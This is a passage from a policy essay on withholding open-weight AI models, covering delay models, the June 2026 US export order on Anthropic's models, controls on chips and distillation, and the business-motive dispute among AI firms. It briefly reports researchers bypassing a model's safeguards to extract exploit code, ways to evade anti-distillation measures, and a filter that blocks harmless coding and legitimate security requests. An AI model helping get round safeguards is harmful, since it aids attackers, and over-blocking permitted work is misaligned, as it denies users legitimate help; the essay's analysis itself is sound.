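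delay = date of the next equivalent source − date of the withheld release

Attackers might also get an equivalent model by stealing it. If a lab withholds weights it would have released in month 5, and a criminal group could steal an equivalent model in month 6, the delay for that group is one month. When the next source is a rival's release, the delay should be measured to the date the rival would release if the first lab held back. Developers learn from each other's published models, so without the month 5 release the rival might not finish until month 9, and the delay would then be four months.

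Labs that each calculate only their own delay can underestimate how long they could delay attackers together. Suppose one lab could publish a model's weights in month 5, a rival could publish an equal model in month 7, and a third lab will publish one in month 12. If only the first lab holds back, attackers get the capability in month 7, a delay of two months. If the rival holds back too, attackers wait until month 12, a delay of seven months. But the first lab might decide that two months aren't worth the trouble, and the rival might decide that its own restraint is pointless once the first lab has published.

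Whether a two-month delay matters depends largely on when defenders start work. If hospitals will finish securing their systems in month 12 regardless, delaying a release from month 5 to month 7 cuts their exposure from seven months to five. But if they start only when the model comes out, and need seven months, the delay postpones their exposure without shortening it.

Slow updates also limit how much a two-month delay can help. Among hospitals that update every six months on different dates, only about a third will install an update in that time. A short delay helps them most when the fix already exists and the next maintenance day is close.

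### Which groups have to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare the effects of withholding on different groups. A laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, under which the developer decides who may use the model;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does;
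- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get the capability another way by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries, copying a hosted model's abilities or waiting for another company's release. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options, but their number grows as public access gets easier. The third group is defenders, the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software.

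The main variable is λ, the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute while the developer withholds its own model. The average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group is still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so publication adds

added capability = q · e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. With equal usefulness (q = 1) and a period of one year, the results are:

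| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Capability added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers, if λ is close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0% | Close to 1 |

Withholding therefore delays opportunistic attackers most and sophisticated attackers least, with defenders in between. Commey's central result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, the advantage reverses. With λ at 0.2 for the attackers and 1.5 for the defenders, publication would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

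This result doesn't show that the laboratory should publish. Commey takes the benefits of access and subtracts the expected harm and a one-time penalty, included because nobody can recall published weights. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores highest, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimal restrictions last. The 1.72 years isn't a recommendation, because the values are illustrative and the figure is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

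Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%.

Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Within these ranges, knowing how much harm unskilled attackers would do matters more than knowing how soon a spy agency would catch up. Commey lists that harm among the unmeasured quantities.

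In the model, a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, and attackers and defenders find theirs independently and at a constant rate. The assumption about how they find substitutes fits theft better than the releases of 2026. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. A release like that reduces the attackers' head start, though defenders who lack hardware or staff may still take longer to use it. It also ends the main benefit of withholding, because opportunistic attackers no longer need the withheld model. Commey's calculation treats their misuse as low for as long as access is controlled, so it overstates the benefit of control if a rival is about to publish a substitute.

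### The order of June 2026

For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of the most capable closed models while a Chinese company published an open-weight model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
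| 13 June | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for the American models. Willison gives both dates for GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA (2026) confirms the second. Accounts that put the Chinese release one day after the order therefore refer to the subscription service, and anyone who wanted a private copy had to wait four days.

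The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too.

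Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, that bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the government has not published its own evidence.

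Six days after the order, four members of Congress also asked in a letter whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged all models by one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it, a step the law did not require for orders issued by letter.

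Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in tests, so it was no substitute for Mythos 5 and did not make the order pointless. Despite the timing, there is no evidence that Z.ai published it in response to the order. But the order probably kept little from attackers, because only vetted partners had been able to use Mythos 5, and ordinary customers got Fable 5 with its safeguards on. Defenders lost access to both models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden removal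 hurt the cyber capabilities of US allies.

### Controls on weights, chips, copying and hosts

Export controls on weights work best before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can help only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are out. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models but not those of open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the classification for model weights.

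Individual letters remain possible. Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if the companies don't follow the voluntary process in a June executive order. That process lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. An American developer about to publish weights might take the warning seriously, but it matters much less to a Beijing company that has already trained its model.

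Controls on chips act earlier, by making the next model slower or more expensive to train. In January 2026 the United States had eased its limits on selling China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) required applicants to name remote users based in China, Russia and several other places. The November rule deals with remote use more broadly. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

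Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Facilities that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting chips among them. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

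Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, far below the threshold. The rule therefore targets large-scale computing, such as training, and will not stop a customer in China from renting enough chips to run a published model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to tell whether the rule delays any release. If it moved the rival's release in the earlier example from month 7 to month 10, the first lab's restraint would delay attackers by five months instead of two. But the rule would not affect models people have already downloaded, and defenders would also have to wait longer for a better open-weight model.

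A rival can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a closed model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirects certain distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which leaves the rival with worse training examples. Fable 5 also redirects some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that these could include legitimate security work.

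Commey's model adds up the rates at which a group obtains a substitute through separate routes. If sophisticated attackers' rate of 0.95 a year consisted of 0.30 from distillation and 0.65 from other routes, an invented split, blocking all distillation would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 to 1.54 years. Nobody has published evidence of how much distillation Anthropic's measure prevents. A rival could try to evade it by spreading its questions over many accounts or making them look like ordinary work. A company that publishes its weights cannot stop others from training on the outputs.

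Hosting platforms could also refuse to distribute a model, but this has little effect when others carry the same file. NVIDIA, for example, began offering GLM-5.2 through its own service on 2 July, 16 days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face. Checks on people who rent a model are more promising, because few opportunistic attackers own 64 accelerators. Withholding weights delays these attackers the most, so identity checks and monitoring by hosts could preserve part of that delay after a release. These measures would help less if hosts elsewhere skipped them, or as strong models became small enough to run on cheaper machines.

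### Preparation time, and who can use it

The best argument for delaying a release is that defenders who get a model first can repair software that everyone else uses. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. If they are right, postponing a release until more software has been repaired helps.

Commey's formula for a defender-first window gives the chance that a typical selected defender finishes deploying its protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

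chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection. Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5 per year, so deployment takes about 21 weeks on average.

| Head start | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, as Z.ai gave its partners with GLM-5.3 | 9% |
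| Two months | 32% |
| 143 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights | 54% |
| No public release at all | 72% |

The inputs are illustrative, so the exact percentages matter less than how they change. Even with an endless head start for defenders, there is a 28% chance that attackers find a substitute first. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. In that case, faster deployment by defenders would help more than a longer head start.

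Uren calls keeping dangerous models from attackers an "unwinnable battle". This is probably true in the long run, because other developers keep publishing stronger weights. But governments need time to harden their systems, so anyone who wants them to do so has reason to welcome a few extra months, if governments use them.

The stronger objection is that withholding weights leaves most defenders without the capability while they wait. A head start for a few dozen large organisations would not have given Hugging Face the model it needed in July 2026.

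Developers can loosen restrictions on defenders without publishing weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a closed model's provider lifts some restrictions for identified responders working on a particular case and keeps records for later review. The provider would still have to decide in advance who qualifies, and small organisations are the easiest to overlook.

The case for a head start also depends on evidence that defenders are using it. On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check flaws that AI finds and pass them to the organisations that can act on them. According to Commey, the announcement said the work had begun but gave no figures for how quickly flaws were repaired. Commey would tie the end of a head start to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that can't install fixes themselves. If few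 of these have been met after six months, the hope that defenders will catch up is not enough to justify a further delay.

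## The business-motive claim and the interests on each side

Keeping a model's weights private can give software makers and hospitals time to prepare. It also protects sellers of closed models from a cheap competitor during that time. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that avoiding competition is the real purpose of the warnings about open models. Most of these critics have commercial interests too. OpenAI and Meta have both changed their positions on openness as their businesses changed.

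### The accusation since 2023

In late October 2023, governments were about to meet at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the gravest risks of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. The same week Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

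The accusation reached cybersecurity in November 2025, after Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. When US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The spies had used Claude, a closed model, so the campaign wasn't evidence against open models in particular, but LeCun was worried about the rules that might follow.

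A month earlier David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and objected mainly to state laws that he thought hurt startups. By July 2026 the subject was Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials suspected of copying American ones. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying on the All-In podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He argued that calling the Chinese models tainted would stop American developers from building on them, as Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had done with Kimi K2.5. In September Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their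 tech is safe*.

Ng returned to the argument after the Hugging Face breach. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers, Ng (2026) wrote that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work was now "aimed at stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture". Ng also said that the makers of closed models were dramatically increasing their lobbying against open ones, but gave no figures.

These three critics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which had published Llama 2 three months before the 2023 post. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, which benefit from cheap models. But in 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor.

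### Insincerity, bias and protection from rivals

The critics make at least three different claims. The harshest is that the companies don't believe their own warnings. Ng came close to this in 2023, when he described fear as something companies create to avoid competing.

People can also be sincere and still be biased by what they stand to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. Such bias can influence which facts a company publishes. Anthropic's choice to compare GLM-5.3 with its own April model may be an example, as may the lack of measurements in Hugging Face's essay on openness.

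The remaining claim is that restrictions could protect the largest AI companies from competition, whatever those companies believe. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the cybersecurity concerns behind Anthropic's proposals credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced models.

A company's motive for supporting a rule and the rule's effects need separate evidence. Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to pay for a $5 million safety test. A company might support the law because it fears cyberattacks, and still profit when a smaller rival can't afford the test. It might instead support the law to get rid of that rival, and fail because the rival raises the money and passes.

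Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when doing so got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it has tried to put prudence ahead of profit.

### What restrictions would be worth to closed developers

Closed models cost more to use than most open-weight ones. In AISI's cyber-range tests, Claude Opus cost nearly twice as much to run as GLM-5.2. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". In the same article, an AI consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

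Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Claude, then moves 60% of the work to an open-weight model that a host rents out at a sixth of the price. The company now pays Anthropic $400,000 and the host $100,000, which halves its bill and reduces Anthropic's revenue by $600,000 a year. If the government banned the open-weight model, some of that work would return to Claude, though the company might decide that some was no longer worth doing. The open model also benefits customers who stay with Claude, because they can threaten to leave and ask for a discount.

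Closed developers would therefore gain from a restriction if it removed a model that their customers would otherwise use. How much they'd gain depends on how easily customers can switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts Anthropic's share of the market for business coding tools at 54% and Claude Code's annual revenue at more than $2.5 billion. PitchBook thinks open-weight models are narrowing the gap on benchmarks but can't match the way Claude Code is built into customers' software systems and compliance procedures. If PitchBook is right, open models threaten Anthropic's business less than the difference in prices suggests, and Anthropic would gain less from restricting them.

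Anthropic still depends heavily on future revenue. It filed for a stock market listing on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from that filing that the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. A lasting fall in the prices Anthropic can charge would make this harder to pay for. But Anthropic was profitable and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it doesn't need restrictions on open models to survive in the near term.

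OpenAI has much the same interest, since it also sells closed models and is preparing to list on the stock market. Google's interests are more mixed, because it earns money from advertising and from renting out computers that run other companies' models.

Compliance costs could hurt smaller rivals even if the law applies equally to every company. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a startup may still depend on a large company to publish the model it builds on. If Meta or Nvidia stopped publishing weights because of new rules, an exempt startup that relied on their models would lose its supplier.

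Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that restrictions could also reduce the leading closed developers' margins by making AI more expensive to use and slowing its adoption.

### What openness is worth to its advocates

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as they do with printers and ink. A company that sells one of them benefits when the other gets cheaper. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so free models are good for its business. In the example above, the host spends part of its $100,000 on chips, and a lower price will probably attract customers who couldn't have afforded Claude.

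Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" and that open ones improve safety and cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia profits from both kinds. Huang and Amodei also have opposing interests over chip exports, because Amodei wants the US government to stop sales of powerful chips to China, where Nvidia would like to do business.

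Many cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out machines for running open models and sell closed models too. Those three also own stakes in closed developers. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest in Anthropic, Microsoft up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Cloud companies can make money from either kind of model, but a ban on open weights would leave their cloud businesses more dependent on a few suppliers.

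Hugging Face earns money from services around the models that people publish on its site, and a ban on Chinese models would remove some of the models that attract developers. The company's account of the July breach is based on direct experience, but the breach also gave it an unusually good example it can use to promote open models.

Releasing open models gains Chinese developers users who might refuse to send their data to a company in Beijing. Z.ai earns nothing directly from a bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but more engineers learn to build on Z.ai's models, and some will pay for its hosted service. Moonshot can charge more directly, because larger companies must negotiate with it before they sell access to Kimi K3.

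Meta makes most of its money from advertising. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Publishing its Llama models therefore cost Meta little revenue, while it reduced what OpenAI and Anthropic could charge for similar models. Meta also avoided becoming dependent on a competitor's model, which Zuckerberg gave as one of his reasons.

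The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many startups that buy or build on AI models and want them to be cheap. It has also invested in OpenAI and in Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Security companies can gain whether open models help attackers or defenders. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, could use open models in its products and might also win customers if criminals used them.

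### The open letter of July 2026

Huang promoted an open letter on 24 July 2026, in his first post on X. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 and was about to publish its weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The letter doesn't mention China.

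The original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, CrowdStrike, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware said that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue, as Hugging Face had in April, that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask officials not to treat all distillation (training one model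 on another's answers) as theft. That would benefit companies that train their models this way, but not the companies whose models supply the answers.

The letter gives little detail on which restrictions would not be premature. A signatory could support safety tests for the strongest open models, or oppose every rule proposed so far, without contradicting it.

Over the following weekend, Google and OpenAI signed too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon, Intel, AMD, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and SpaceX, whose AI business sells the closed model Grok. Interconnects AI, where Lambert writes about open models, also signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter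 Except Anthropic* (2026) notes that even Anthropic's biggest investor had signed.

The signatures show that selling closed models doesn't determine a company's public position, but Google and OpenAI may still have been worried about open weights. Both had already published weaker models, and signing a general statement against premature restrictions didn't commit either company to publishing its best one.

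After the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. The alliance calls on regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded on 27 July, rejecting the accusation that Anthropic was trying to shield its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He writes that banning American companies from using them would protect US AI developers from competition but do nothing about criminals and spies, who are unlikely to be American companies that obey the law.

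Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. A lesser concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei thinks open weights may add to this risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Amodei also disputes the letter's suggestion that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests to settle the matter. In the statement's example from biology, an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus, but a vaccination campaign takes years.

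Amodei asks for three measures: a ban on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. None of these is a ban on open weights, which is consistent with his claim that he has never sought one.

These measures would still affect open-weight developers more than you would expect from the word "testing". Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the first two measures are meant to slow Chinese labs down. If those measures worked, Anthropic would face weaker competition, whatever its reason for proposing them. The effect of mandatory tests depends on the standard developers have to meet. There are good safety reasons for the worst-version standard that Tse and colleagues recommend, but making it a legal requirement would also favour closed developers.

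### What companies have asked lawmakers for

Many of the same questions were disputed in California in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Such harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

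Open-weight developers had a particular reason to object, because if someone spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer kept some responsibility for the result. Meta can't supervise how other people fine-tune Llama the way the seller of a closed model can supervise its customers' fine-tuning.

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google and OpenAI, two of the leading sellers of closed models, had opposed a bill that critics said would protect such companies, so the dispute didn't split companies strictly by whether their models were open or closed.

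Two years later Anthropic proposed federal rules of its own in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that developers test their most powerful models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and secure their weights. The government could block a dangerous release. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

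Those thresholds would spare small startups, and they might also spare some capable open-weight models. Engineers estimate the computing used in a model's main training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model that used 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Even above the limit, a laboratory with $400 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. The framework therefore applies more clearly to Anthropic and its largest rivals than to small competitors, which weakens the claim that its purpose is to crush the smaller companies. It also fits poorly with Amodei's July demand for tests of every sufficiently capable model, because a small, exempt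 company can still publish a dangerous one.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than a billion dollars in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in Congress, and argued that it could even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Hashim wrote that it looked as though Anthropic's business interests had won.

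Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft bill put the published framework into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply and rejects it, arguing that companies circulate bills to show what they are asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft. Critics have accused Anthropic of serving its business interests both by seeking regulation and by seeking too little of it.

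Amodei proposed stricter rules on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
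- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

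Amodei would combine these rules with tighter controls on chips, remote computing and distillation, so that Chinese developers couldn't use the slowdown to catch up.

Whether a speed limit would help Anthropic depends on how the limit is designed. If all companies had to slow down by the same proportion, the current leaders would stay ahead for longer. If the law instead capped the abilities of the strongest model, rivals could catch up while the leaders waited. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed training its next model from November to January, but Mowshowitz interprets its share filing to mean that it won't slow down much further unless the rest of the industry does too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

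OpenAI also wants federal rules, and it has at times asked for more direct limits on Chinese models than Anthropic has. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In Massachusetts, however, Anthropic backed a state bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI backed a version without those provisions.

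Google has asked Congress to replace differing state laws with a single federal one. Andreessen Horowitz wants that too, and has urged lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks similarly wants product liability, not government approval, to discipline developers. Meta and Nvidia backed the July letter's requests by signing it. These policies would spare startup investors and chip sellers some costs, while stricter ones might shield developers of closed models from competition.

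| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Some responsibility for altered copies |
| Ban that US officials considered (July 2026) | American businesses that use Chinese models | Fewer customers for Chinese open models, with little effect on criminals |
| Open letter (July 2026) | Nobody | No new limits until someone shows a need for them |
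| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Large developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The same tests as closed models, with small developers exempt |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | All frontier companies, with separate controls aimed at China | Government could block a release, and Chinese labs would have less computing power |

Lobbying spending gives a rough idea of each company's political reach. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Those totals predate most of the current dispute, and Meta's covers many subjects besides AI. Larger sums have since gone into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that announced more than $100 million in August 2025 to support candidates opposed to heavy AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million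 in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Brockman has also given $26 million to a group that supports President Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

### Companies that changed position

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building advanced AI. He explained that the word "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was useful in the meantime for recruiting staff. Elon Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI published the emails in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk. They show that someone can give both safety and business reasons for closing research, or for keeping it open, in the same message.

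OpenAI kept the weights of its main models private from GPT-3 onwards. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model had shaken technology shares, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and the company released gpt-oss that August. Its public statements went back and forth in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Axios reported its warnings to policymakers, and the next day Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI signed Huang's letter that weekend, but in mid-August Brockman warned about open-weight models with strong hacking abilities. These positions would be consistent if OpenAI favoured open models up to some level of danger, but it hasn't said what that level is.

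Meta moved in the other direction. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives because more people could examine it. A year later, while spending heavily to build what he called superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then kept its Muse models closed before returning to some open releases. This change was compatible with the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg said that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sold access to its models. That reason for openness applies only as long as Meta doesn't become such a company.

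## How to test whether a safety warning is a cover for business

Anthropic would probably sell more if its customers had no open-weight models to switch to, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments restricted those models. These incentives affect how far to trust the two companies on points that outsiders can't check, but they don't show whether GLM-5.3 will help criminals break into hospitals.

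### Why a motive can't refute a warning

Accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. One example is arguing that GLM-5.3 can't write exploits because Anthropic, which says it can, sells closed models. Another is arguing that open models can't help defenders because Nvidia sells chips.

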